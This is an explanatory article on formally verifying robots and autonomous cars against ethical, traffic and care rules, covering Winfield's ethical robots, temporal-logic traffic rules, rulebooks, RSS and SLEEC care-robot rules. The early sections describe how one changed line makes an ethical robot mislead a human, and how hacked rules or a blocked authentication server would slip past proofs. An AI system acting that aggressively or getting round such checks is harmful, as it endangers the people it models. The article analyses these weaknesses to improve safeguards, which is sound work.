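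The researchers therefore had AJPF assume that the comparisons are transitive and that no two tasks beat each other. This made the search small enough to finish, which let them prove that the module always selects a task. In a supplement, they justify the assumptions with an informal proof, which requires that no two tasks have exactly the same distance or time. If two tasks tied on every measure, neither would beat the other, and the module would select neither. The researchers left that case to future work.

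### One changed line

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) asked how much work it would take to turn an ethical robot into a harmful one. They used two NAO robots, one standing in for a human, and a game with two buttons, one of which wins. Only the ethical robot knows which button wins. It predicts which button the human is heading for and considers five options: do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button. It assumes that the human will go where it points.

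For each option, the program calculates how desirable the predicted outcome is for the human (*q*h) and for the robot (*q*e). Both values are close to 1 for somebody who ends up far from the losing button and close to 0 for somebody who ends up on it. One line of code then determines the value of the option:

| Version | Value of an option | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q*h | Points out the winning button if the human is heading for the other one |
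| Competitive | *q*e | Goes to the winning button itself, whatever the human does |
| Aggressive | −*q*h | Points to the losing button if the human is heading for the winning one |

The rest of the program is the same in all three versions. To help someone, the robot has to predict what they will do and what would be good for them, and it can use the same predictions to hurt them.

Winfield had earlier concluded, in *Ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges*, that people should try to build ethical robots, because the benefits far outweighed the hazards. After these experiments he was no longer sure. His Robohub article *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) describes three risks. A manufacturer might build in rules that exploit its customers. A user or technician might change the settings, by mistake or on purpose. Hackers might change the rules of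 a whole fleet of driverless cars, which he considers the most serious risk. He thinks robots with explicit ethics are uniquely vulnerable because a few rules control so much of their behaviour. By 2025, he knew of no ethical robots in real-world use and thought there would probably be none for some years.

Those few explicit rules also make verification possible, which Vanderelst and Winfield had listed as an advantage of a separate ethical layer. Leaving the rules out would not remove all of the danger. The aggressive robot is effective because it can predict people, and a driverless car has to predict pedestrians to avoid hitting them. Winfield's argument is strongest for robots that would have no reason other than ethics to model the people around them.

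### What a new proof would catch

The maker has to run the check again after any change to the program. Whether the check finds a harmful change depends on where in the program that change is.

AJPF would report a failed property if somebody altered the 2015 engine so that a human's fall counted as harmless, or reordered the laws in Bremner and colleagues' decision module. It would not detect a wrongly added minus sign in the Python function that compares the human's distances from danger, because it treats that function's results as arbitrary inputs and never examines the function itself. All the proofs would still succeed, but the robot would prefer the tasks that brought the human closest to danger. To catch this, the maker would have to test the function or verify it separately, for example with a theorem prover. The function is short, so this should not be hard, but somebody has to realise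 that the original proof does not cover it.

Checking again also does not prevent changes made after the robot leaves the factory. To address these, Winfield suggests encrypting the rules and having the robot authenticate them. In *The dark side of ethical robots*, Winfield describes a secure server that issues a cryptographic "ethics ticket", which the robot needs before it can use its ethical functions. Such a server could confirm that the robot is running the verified rules, which a proof cannot do.

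The designer must also decide what happens when authentication fails. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest disabling the robot, which could be dangerous if it is a car on a motorway. In the Robohub article, the robot carries on without its ethical rules, so an attacker could switch off the rules by blocking the connection. Winfield concedes that neither encryption nor authentication would stop determined hackers who were willing to steal the keys.

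These safeguards also wouldn't stop a manufacturer that wrote the aggressive line of code itself, since the server would confirm that the robot was running what its maker intended. Winfield sees no technical remedy for this. He relies on the damage to a company's reputation if people find out, standards such as BS 8611 (a British guide to the ethical design of robots), and legislation.

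## How are road traffic rules written so that a car can be checked against them?

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws, requires drivers to keep a safe distance, meaning enough to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes hard. Human drivers estimate this distance, but a program that checks a car against the rule needs a specific distance in metres and a definition of "in front".

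Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, formalise traffic rules through codification and concretisation. They first codify a rule by writing it in temporal logic, leaving terms such as "safe distance" undefined. They then concretise it by defining those terms using positions, speeds and accelerations, which they found harder.

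### One rule from law to formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) formalised nine rules for German motorways, drawing on the German traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Before writing any logic, they restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check the restatement.

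Their safe-distance rule concerns the "ego vehicle", which is the car under examination, and any other vehicle *o* within sensor range. It uses four predicates, each of which is true or false at a given moment:

- same_lane(ego, o): the two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common.
- in_front(o, ego): the rear bumper of o is further along the road than the front bumper of ego.
- cut_in(o, ego): o straddles two lanes, one of them ego's, and points towards ego's lane.
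- safe_gap(ego, o): the gap between the two is larger than the safe distance.

The formula is in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators of LTL. This version also has operators that refer to the past. O[0,3] means "at some moment in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous moment".

□((same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front(o, ego) ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P¬cut_in(o, ego))) → safe_gap(ego, o))

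The part cut_in ∧ P¬cut_in is true only at the moment a cut-in starts. The rule requires the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle started cutting in during the last three seconds.

The exception keeps ego from breaking the rule every time another car cuts in ahead of it. But the formula then places no requirement on ego for three seconds, so ego could ignore the other car for two seconds, brake sharply, and still satisfy the formula.

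### The distance between two cars

A car that brakes at a constant rate *b* from speed *v* travels *v*²/2*b* before it stops. Ego also travels some way during its reaction time *t*, before it starts to brake. If both vehicles brake as hard as they can, ego stops behind the other one as long as the gap at the start was larger than

*d* = *v*ego · *t* + *v*ego²/2*b*ego − *v*o²/2*b*o

Maierhofer and colleagues set the reaction time at 0.3 seconds and the hardest braking at 10 m/s² for ego and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead. If ego drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h), ego covers 9 metres before it brakes and 45 metres while braking. The car ahead covers 29.8 metres while braking, so the safe distance is 9 + 45 − 29.8 = 24.2 metres.

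The result depends heavily on the assumed values:

| Ego's speed | Speed of car ahead | Ego's hardest braking | Reaction time | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 25 m/s | 10 m/s² | 0.3 s | 24.2 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 10 m/s² | 0.3 s | 11.1 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 8 m/s² | 0.3 s | 22.4 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 10 m/s² | 1 s | 32.1 m |

Slightly worn brakes double the distance in the second row, and a human reaction time nearly triples it. The treaty gives none of these values, so whoever sets them decides what the rule requires. A car that obeys the formula assuming it can brake at 10 m/s² is not safe on a road where it can brake at only 8 m/s².

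### A collision before either car stops

The formula for *d* compares the places where the two cars stop, which is not always enough. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016) used the theorem prover Isabelle to work out when the formula fails, starting from the equations of motion for two braking cars with no reaction time.

If ego stops short of the place where the other car began to brake, there is no collision. If ego's stopping point is level with the other car's or beyond it, there is one. If ego's stopping point is between those two places, the cars may or may not collide. Suppose ego drives at 30 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s², while the car ahead drives at 20 m/s and brakes at only 5 m/s². Ego needs 45 metres to stop and the other car needs 40, so with a gap of 8 metres, ego's stopping point is 3 metres short of the other car's.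 But ego starts out much faster and hits the other car after 1.1 seconds, while both are still moving.

When the ego vehicle is faster, brakes harder and would stop sooner than the other vehicle, the safe distance is (*v*ego − *v*o)²/2(*b*ego − *b*o), which comes to 10 metres here. Rizaldi and colleagues built a checker from the complete analysis and proved that it accepts a situation exactly when no collision follows. They then used Isabelle to generate executable code from the checker and ran the code on recorded traffic from US Highway 101. The 2017 paper added a reaction time. Rizaldi and Immler (2026) keep a current version of the original proof online, so anyone can rerun it.

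Maierhofer and colleagues avoid the complication by assuming that the vehicle ahead can always brake harder than the ego vehicle. This is cautious because a vehicle that brakes less hard than assumed is further ahead at every moment.

### What recorded drivers did

Maierhofer and colleagues ran their formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways, each several seconds long. The drivers were human.

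| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.9% |
| Do not overtake on the right | 99.2% |
| Do not impede the traffic | 99.8% |
| Do not stop; do not turn or reverse; leave a lane for emergency vehicles | 100% each |
| All of these | 36.6% |

Ordinary overtaking may explain part of the low figure for distance. A car at 130 km/h that closes in on a lorry at 80 km/h needs a gap of about 52 metres until it has left the lorry's lane, and many drivers are closer than that when they pull out. The assumed reaction time does not explain the low figure, because 0.3 seconds is short for a human and so makes the required gap smaller.

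Nobody in the recordings stopped, reversed or met a traffic jam, so the perfect scores show only that these formulas raise no false alarms, not that they would catch an offender. The ninth rule, about vehicles joining from a slip road, is not in the table because the recorded stretches had no slip roads.

### Checking a recording, restricting a planner, proving a program

For a recorded trip, "always" means "throughout the recording", and a program only has to evaluate the formula on existing data. Rizaldi and colleagues want to run their checkers on data from a car's black box, for instance to settle after an accident whether the car obeyed the law. The black box would also have to record the surrounding vehicles. Such a check uses measured positions, so it tests the car's behaviour rather than its beliefs, but it covers only that trip.

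A planner can use the same formulas to reject trajectories before the car drives them, but some formulas depend on future events. The slip-road rule forbids ego to move into the right-hand lane if a vehicle ahead on the slip road is about to join the motorway, which the formula defines as being on the motorway at some later moment. A program checking a recording can look ahead in the file, but a car on the road has to predict what the vehicle will do, and prediction usually assumes that other drivers obey the rules. Gressenbuch and Althoff, in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* (2021), therefore trained neural networks to predict when other vehicles will break them.

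The slip-road formula also sets no time limit on ego's own change of lane. Read literally, it forbids ego to move right for the rest of the trip once a vehicle has joined from the slip road while ego was in the left lane. This hardly matters in a recording of a few seconds, but a planner that applied the formula to a whole journey could keep the car in the left lane for hours, in breach of the duty to keep right. Limiting the temporal operator to a few seconds would fix this.

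Researchers can prove in advance that a decision-maker obeys a rule only if they can examine every possible execution of its program. Alves, Dennis and Fisher took this approach, encoding junction rules from the UK Highway Code in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. A property might read □(**A** enter(junction) → **B** clear(junction)), meaning that the agent enters the junction only when it believes the junction is clear. Because the property concerns the agent's beliefs, the proof would hold even if the camera had missed a cyclist. A check of accurate recordings could expose that mistake.

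Belief formulas of this kind leave out distances and deadlines. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) sets out a plan to include them. Researchers would write the spatial part of a Highway Code rule, such as a stop sign ahead, in the logic that *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) develops for junctions. They would draw the order of events as a diagram and add clocks for the timing, which would give a timed automaton. They would then build the agent from the automaton and model-check both.

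### "Endangered", "abruptly" and "as soon as possible"

Maierhofer and colleagues explain that traffic law is imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases on incomplete evidence. A formula must be precise, so its writer has to settle in advance what a court would otherwise decide afterwards.

Sometimes a vague word, such as "endanger", can be reduced to a term that is already defined. German law says that a driver who moves left to overtake must not endanger anybody behind. From court decisions and legal commentaries, Rizaldi and colleagues concluded that the law lets the overtaking driver make the driver behind slow down, provided the driver behind can do so safely. They therefore formalized the rule as □(begin_overtaking → safe_distance_behind). They interpreted the ban on "obstructing" the overtaken vehicle in the same way.

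The overtaking driver must also return to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues avoided setting an arbitrary deadline in seconds by writing the rule as □(merging ↔ safe_to_return), which means that the car starts to merge exactly when it has left enough room. This works only if safe_to_return is true at the first suitable moment and at no other. If it were also true at later moments, the car would have to start merging again at each one.

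Other terms have to be defined with numbers. For Maierhofer and colleagues, a car with no vehicle ahead brakes "abruptly" if it decelerates at more than 2 m/s². A "slightly higher speed" is less than 20 km/h higher, and a queue counts as congestion if at least three vehicles ahead in the lane are moving at 10 km/h or less. Some exceptions are hard to define even with numbers. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) considers the German rule that drivers must keep right unless the density of traffic justifies departing from it.

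The most consequential definition may be the one for junctions. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) define what it means not to endanger another vehicle where two paths cross:

- Ego does not make the other vehicle brake at 1 m/s² or more within 15 metres behind it.
- Ego is out of the crossing area at least one second before the other vehicle enters.
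- Ego does not enter until half a second after the other vehicle has left.

A lawyer could dispute each number, which is an advantage over a rule that leaves the numbers unstated. But the study assumes that the car being checked has a clear view of the junction, and its definition of danger does not yet cover pedestrians and cyclists, the people a car most easily endangers.

The researchers tested five junction rules on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. At two real junctions, almost everybody gave way correctly. About 90% complied with the stop-sign rule, a poor result because most vehicles never passed a stop sign and so complied automatically. Many drivers rolled slowly over the line, and others stopped on or just beyond it. In the simulations, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

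The stop-sign formula requires a car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line. A driver who stopped for two seconds would fail, although a police officer might well accept the stop. When ordinary drivers violate a formula, either they are breaking the law or the formula is stricter than the law, and recordings alone are not enough to determine which.

### Translation by language model

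Writing traffic rules as logical formulas by hand takes both legal and logical expertise, and each country has its own traffic code. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, covers TR2MTL, a 2024 system that uses a large language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic.

The measured accuracy of such a translation depends on what its testers compare. A formula can be grammatical, closely resemble the correct one and still mean something absurd. People write such formulas too. The printed definition of unnecessary braking by Maierhofer and colleagues has the form "the car brakes unnecessarily if and only if its slowing down *implies* that one of two conditions holds". An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so a car that is not slowing down would count as braking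 unnecessarily. "Implies" should be "and". Since 95% of the recorded vehicles passed, the program presumably used the right version.

Comparing that formula with a reference formula symbol by symbol would find one mistake and give a high score. Running it on ordinary traffic would expose the mistake at once, because nearly every car would fail. To catch formulas that wrongly let offenders pass, testers need examples of offences. The junction study includes hand-built scenarios for this purpose, such as a car that runs a red light. Testers could run the same tests on a translated rule before anybody relied on it.

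### When a car should cross the solid line

Rules also conflict. The duty to keep a safe distance may require hard braking that another rule forbids. Maierhofer and colleagues resolved this conflict with an exception under which braking never counts as unnecessary while the car is too close to the vehicle ahead. Such exceptions cover only the conflicts that somebody foresaw, so *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes running the timed automata for several rules side by side to find others. The 2026 workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes work on "moral traffic agents" that would resolve such conflicts on the road.

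In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a general method they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that assigns a number to every possible course of events, where zero means full compliance and a larger number means a worse violation. For a speed limit, the number can be the time the car spent over the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Because violations are graded, a car that cannot avoid breaking a rule can choose the action that breaks it least.

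The rulebook ranks the rules but may leave some pairs unranked. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. A rulebook measures how badly each rule is violated, whereas the aircraft in the earlier emergencies counted violated principles.

In the simplest example, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle, and the only free space is across a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses it, a choice hardly anyone would object to.

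Passing a stationary vehicle is less clear, because the car could also wait. Censi and colleagues consider four paths, and for this case suppose that the edge of the lane is a solid line:

| Path | Blocked? | Crosses the line? | Too close to the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: straight ahead | Yes | No | Yes |
| b: past the vehicle, within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| c: past the vehicle, over the line | No | Yes | No |
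| d: the same with a wider detour | No | Yes | No |

A rule against being blocked ranks highest and a preference for short paths ranks lowest. Path a is therefore the worst because it leaves the car blocked, and c is better than d because it is shorter. If the rulebook does not rank staying in lane against keeping clear of obstacles, b and c cannot be compared. The car squeezes past within its lane (b) if lane-keeping ranks higher, and crosses the line (c) if clearance does. The two rankings produced these two paths in planning tests for a Renault Zoe. If the lane were too narrow for b, the car would cross the line under either ranking.

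Censi and colleagues proved that certain changes to a rulebook never reverse its existing strict preferences. A manufacturer can rank two rules that were unranked, merge two rules of equal rank in a suitable way, or add a rule below all the others. A government could therefore fix the most important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. The researchers argue that public debate, rather than engineers, should settle the priorities for safety and liability. Their production cars used about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

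A strict ranking has a drawback here too, because the car will break a lower-ranked rule for even a tiny gain on a higher-ranked one. Suppose clearance ranks above lane-keeping and the required clearance is one metre. If the car would have only 99 centimetres by staying in its lane, it will cross a solid line to gain the last centimetre.

In another of their tests, a car at 9.5 m/s suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, both moving slowly towards it, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane. It cannot stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the oncoming lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. If collisions that are the car's fault count as worse than those caused by others, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is on the wrong side of the road, at a higher speed. A regulator might accept that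 ranking, but should know that it puts liability ahead of the force of the impact.

### What a car ought to ensure

Censi and colleagues relate this ranking of blame to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye, then a division of Intel. Mobileye proposes that no accidents would happen if all cars followed the rules, which include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and not taking right of way unless others give it. A car also need not wait forever for a perfect gap. According to the junction study, RSS is not based on any national law.

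In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) examined RSS with a deontic logic, a logic of obligation. They argue that □ ("always") cannot stand for "ought", because whatever is always true is true now, but a driver who ought to give way may fail to do so. They used philosopher John Horty's logic, in which obligations come from values. The designer gives every possible future a value. An action is optimal unless some other action is better whatever the other drivers do, and the car ought to ensure something if every optimal action guarantees it.

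Suppose a car at a merge can yield or not, with these values:

| | The other car gives way | The other car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 8 | 8 |
| Do not yield | 7 | 0 (collision) |

Yielding is better in both columns, so it is the only optimal action. Because yielding guarantees that there is no collision, the car ought to ensure that there is none. If the designer raises the 7 to 10, perhaps to shorten journeys, neither action is better in both columns, so both are optimal. Not yielding may end in a collision, so the car is no longer obliged to ensure that there is none, even though a collision is as bad as before.

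Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found the same effect with a model checker they built for this logic. They applied it to a published controller for motorway driving, which they had modified to include a second car. With one set of values, the controller was obligated to avoid a collision at the next step when merging, but with another it no longer had that obligation and was permitted to drive aggressively. The checker establishes which obligations follow from a controller's values, not whether the controller meets them or whether the values are good.

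The original controller had no obligation to avoid collisions while it was still taking part in traffic, because a reckless driver could always hit it and no action of its own could guarantee safety. In this logic, avoiding a collision is therefore an obligation of the drivers as a group. That seems right about guarantees, but a regulator would still want each car to have some obligation of its own, such as never choosing the more dangerous action.

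Formalising RSS exposed a problem with its right-of-way rule. A natural first version obliges each car to ensure that it does not proceed unless everyone has given way to it. A car that skids on a wet road and cannot avoid proceeding can satisfy this rule only if everyone else gives way, so it becomes obliged to make them do so. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced this version with a duty not to proceed without right of way. They also gave the whole group a duty to give somebody right of way, because otherwise all the cars might wait forever. They left out two RSS rules, on limited visibility and on avoiding accidents where possible, which they considered too vague to formalise.

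Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main objection is that RSS makes a car responsible only for collisions it is involved in. A car that brakes repeatedly for no reason may cause the driver behind to brake as well, and a third driver to run into the second. Under RSS, the first car is not responsible for that accident. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas express this as permission not to refrain from facilitating the accident. In their logic, not refraining from something when one could is the same as doing it, so RSS allows a car to facilitate accidents between others.

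The example is convincing, but the formula does not match it closely. Its operator applies only when the car's action *guarantees* the accident, and repeated braking rarely does, because the third driver may be paying attention. To cover the usual case, the formula would have to include actions that only make an accident more likely, but this logic cannot express probability.

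## How are care robots checked against safety and ethical requirements?

The Care-O-bot is a mobile "robot butler" with an arm, a tray, coloured lights and a synthetic voice. One operates in the Robot House, a suburban house near Hatfield that the University of Hertfordshire has fitted with more than 50 sensors, including on the fridge door and sofa seats. Such robots have no equivalent of the highway code. The Care-O-bot's programmers gave it a database of 31 behaviours, such as answering the doorbell and reminding the resident to take medicine. Researchers from Liverpool and Hertfordshire tried to prove how the robot would act on them.

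### From household rules to a model

Each behaviour has a condition and a list of actions. For example, if the fridge has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet mentioned it, the robot turns its light yellow, drives to the living room, turns the light white, says "The fridge door is open!" and offers the resident some options on a screen. The robot performs one behaviour at a time. If several conditions hold, it picks the behaviour with the highest priority. Some behaviours are interruptible, which means they stop as soon as the condition for a higher-priority one becomes true.

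In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014) rewrote the database in Brahms, a language for modelling teams of people and robots, and used a program to translate the result for the Spin checker. Their model covers noon to 6 p.m. on one day. A simulated resident can watch television, change rooms, send the robot somewhere or do nothing. They proved four properties, including that whenever the robot believes the resident has sent it to the kitchen, it eventually believes it is there. Each check covered at least 652,573 states and took 20 to 31 seconds.

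Dixon, Webster and colleagues, in *The fridge door is open*, then translated the behaviours by hand for another checker, NuSMV. They left out the resident and let any sensor change at any moment, so the doorbell could ring while the fridge was open. They also added the priorities and interruptions, which the first model lacked. The new model was still smaller, with 130,593 reachable states, because it avoided the overhead of Brahms and ignored short delays. The researchers checked seven properties, each in under 13 seconds:

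| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the robot has not mentioned it, the robot eventually goes to the living room and then does so | False |
| The same, once the robot has selected this behaviour | True |
| If the resident sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | False |
| The same, if the robot at some point selects this behaviour | False |
| If the sofa is occupied, the television is on and the robot has not watched for an hour, it eventually goes to the sofa and suggests watching together | False |
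| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray eventually goes up and the robot then records this | True |
| If a fridge alert becomes due while the robot is carrying out an order to go to the kitchen, it drops the order at the next step, unless its tray is moving | True |

The researchers had expected all seven results. The first study had proved its own versions of the kitchen and television properties, but it modelled a house where the doorbell never rang and only one behaviour could become due at a time. In the new model, a more important behaviour can run before a less important one or interrupt it.

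A "false" result in the table does not always indicate a fault. For example, the first property fails if somebody closes the fridge while the robot is answering the doorbell. The robot then never announces that the fridge is open, which is the desired behaviour. The researchers could have found the failures that matter by adding the condition that the fridge stays open and the assumption that more urgent events eventually stop.

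Medicine matters more than the fridge. The first study's property about it was

□(**B**clock 5pm → ◇**B**robot medicineDue)

where the word after each **B** names who holds the belief. When the clock reaches 5 p.m., the robot eventually believes that medicine is due. Webster and colleagues derived this from the requirement that the robot remind the resident, but the formula covers neither the reminder nor whether the resident takes the medicine. None of the seven later properties concerns medicine either.

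The robot's medicine behaviours have priority 50 and are interruptible, the fridge alert has priority 60, and answering the doorbell has priority 70. An open fridge can therefore interrupt a reminder to take medicine. That may be harmless if the reminder always restarts, which a model checker could establish. But the priorities still rank the resident's health against a warm fridge, even though they look like scheduling details.

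Translating behaviours by hand is slow and prone to error. *CRutoN* (Gainer, Dixon and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that automatically translates sets of the robot's rules into NuSMV input. Automation matters because the robot's users can also create behaviours, as *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* notes. Suppose a carer teaches the robot to fetch a drink at 5 p.m. and gives this priority 60. The robot would fetch the drink instead of giving the medicine reminder, and few carers would read through 31 existing behaviours to find the clash. *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference* (Koay, Webster and colleagues, 2021) reports a proof-of-concept study of using verification to detect such clashes.

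### Rules that depend on the person

The right response for a care robot depends much more on the person it is looking after than traffic law depends on the driver, since traffic law mostly applies to everyone alike. One resident may welcome a second reminder that another would find humiliating. A closed door protects privacy, but it can make a room dangerously hot for somebody who is exercising. Townsend and colleagues proposed SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules for such cases. Each rule has a default response followed by exceptions.

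*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) analyses a standard example set in a nursing home. When a user asks the robot to open the curtains, it should do so unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why. If the undressed user is highly distressed, however, the robot should open the curtains anyway.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group that includes ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users can write such rules. The developers first list what the robot can sense and do. The group then chooses the principles that matter for this robot and finds a measurable stand-in, or "proxy", for each. For example, a person's spoken assent can stand in for their autonomy if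 the robot can recognise speech. Finally, the group decides what the robot should do with each ability and writes these decisions as rules. This may send the developers back to the first step, for example because a camera that detects falls also threatens privacy, or because a robot that can detect a fall needs some way to call for help.

Calinescu and colleagues' example is ALMI, a prototype that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. Its developers chose these tasks with prospective users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Three of its rules, in slightly plainer notation, are:

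| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is mealtime | Inform the user within 10 minutes | The user is occupied: remind them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | |
| R3 | A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not assent: do not call within 4 minutes |

### A refusal, a fire and an unconscious person

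R2 and R3 conflict. Suppose a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. R2 requires a call by minute three, but R3 forbids one until minute four. The SLEEC-TK toolkit finds such conflicts by translating the rules into a process algebra, a notation for interacting processes, and passing them to a model checker. It also finds redundant rules, which the robot obeys automatically whenever it obeys another rule. For instance, a rule to call within five minutes of a smoke alarm would be redundant because of R2.

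Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban in R3 to one minute. The robot can then always call in time after a smoke alarm, which removes the contradiction. But even when there is no fire, R3 neither requires nor forbids a call after the first minute, so it no longer protects a conscious person who has fallen and keeps refusing help. An explicit exception for fire would have kept the refusal in force the rest of the time. Calinescu and colleagues' description of the robot's software gives the smoke alarm priority over the refusal, but the revised rules do not. If the software follows the description and the checker examines the rules, the behaviour being checked differs slightly from the robot's.

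R3 has a worse problem. An unconscious person cannot assent, so R3 forbids the call during the four minutes when it matters most. Comparing rules in pairs would not reveal this, because it involves only one rule. A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole set of rules into first-order logic and compares it with a list of behaviours the robot must avoid and a list of functions it must still be able to perform. The tool can detect the problem with R3 only if somebody has put calling help for an unresponsive person on the second list, in which case it reports that the rules are too restrictive. Calinescu and colleagues fix R3 by applying the ban only to responsive people, so the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether anybody answers.

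*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) lists five checks for rules. Two detect conflicts, and the other three detect redundancy, excessive restriction and "insufficiency", which means the rules still allow something harmful. The tool highlights the cause of each problem in the rules themselves, so people who cannot read formal logic can help fix the rules. Its developers tried it with eight stakeholders in a preliminary study.

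A robot can still break well-formed rules, so a further check compares the rules with a model of the robot's software. This lets developers correct the design before a real emergency. In one candidate design for ALMI, the robot finished what it was doing before it dealt with an emergency. The checker returned a counterexample in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and two more to obtain assent, so it calls for help after five minutes instead of four.

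### Nine rules for a rehabilitation centre

Another approach is runtime enforcement, which means monitoring a system as it runs and changing its actions when they would break a rule. The monitors for broken assumptions described earlier only raise an alarm.

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built an enforcer called SLEEC@run.time. Their scenario is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre that guides diabetic patients through exercises and a strict diet. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends the robot their heart rate, activity and glucose trends. Nine rules govern the robot's conduct:

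| Rule | Subject | What it requires, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| S1, S1a, S1b | Starting a session | Close the door for patients who care about privacy; if the room is too warm, ask to leave it open, and alert the nurse if they refuse |
| S2 | A pause in the exercises | Show the next exercise, with three exceptions |
| S2a | A patient who complains of tiredness | Encourage them, unless they prefer to exercise in silence |
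| S3 | Requests for a patient's data | Share the data, unless the patient has not consented or the person asking is unauthorised |
| S4 | Requests for food between meals | Explain why not, unless the patient's glucose is low; then give an approved snack and inform the nurse |
| S5 | A patient who is not ready for a meal | Remind them, with exceptions for sleep and low blood sugar |
| S6 | Serving the meal | Follow the diet, with approved alternatives for some patients |

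The researchers noted which principles each part of a rule serves and which it sacrifices. Refusing requests for food between meals, for example, prevents harm but sacrifices dignity and autonomy. People can disagree about these labels. Four academics in computing-related fields, who had all published on SLEEC rules, reviewed the set. One thought the ban on sharing data without consent reflected a legal duty, while two others thought it protected autonomy. The researchers adopted the first reviewer's view.

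The enforcer works in three steps. A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions, such as "too warm" for 26 °C or more. A second program evaluates the rules and returns the robot's obligations. A third turns those obligations into tasks, which override the robot's existing plans. The rules are in a separate file that staff can replace while the robot is running.

The researchers generated 750 test cases with random conditions, and each time the enforcer returned exactly the obligations they expected. The robot received its obligation an average of 76.1 milliseconds after the simulated change in conditions, and 104 milliseconds at most. Evaluating the rules took less than two milliseconds of that time.

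In another 5,500 tests with artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses (defaults and exceptions combined). This growth should rarely matter, because the largest set that De Sanctis and colleagues used for comparison, designed for a car, has 39 rules, and artificial sets of about that size took 15 milliseconds to evaluate. The researchers also demonstrated rule S2 on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype does not yet handle delays or deadlines, so it cannot enforce the one-minute rest that S2 prescribes.

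### A patient who gets hurt before any encouragement

Rule S2 applies during training when the patient is not exercising. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The exceptions, in order, are that the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, that the robot has already encouraged them, and that they have a physical problem resulting from the exercises. De Sanctis and colleagues write that the last exception takes priority over the others, which may suggest that a physical problem always brings the nurse. Their formula and their code require more. An exception counts only if every earlier one also holds:

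| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Show the next exercise after a minute |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Encourage the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask on the screen how to continue |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |

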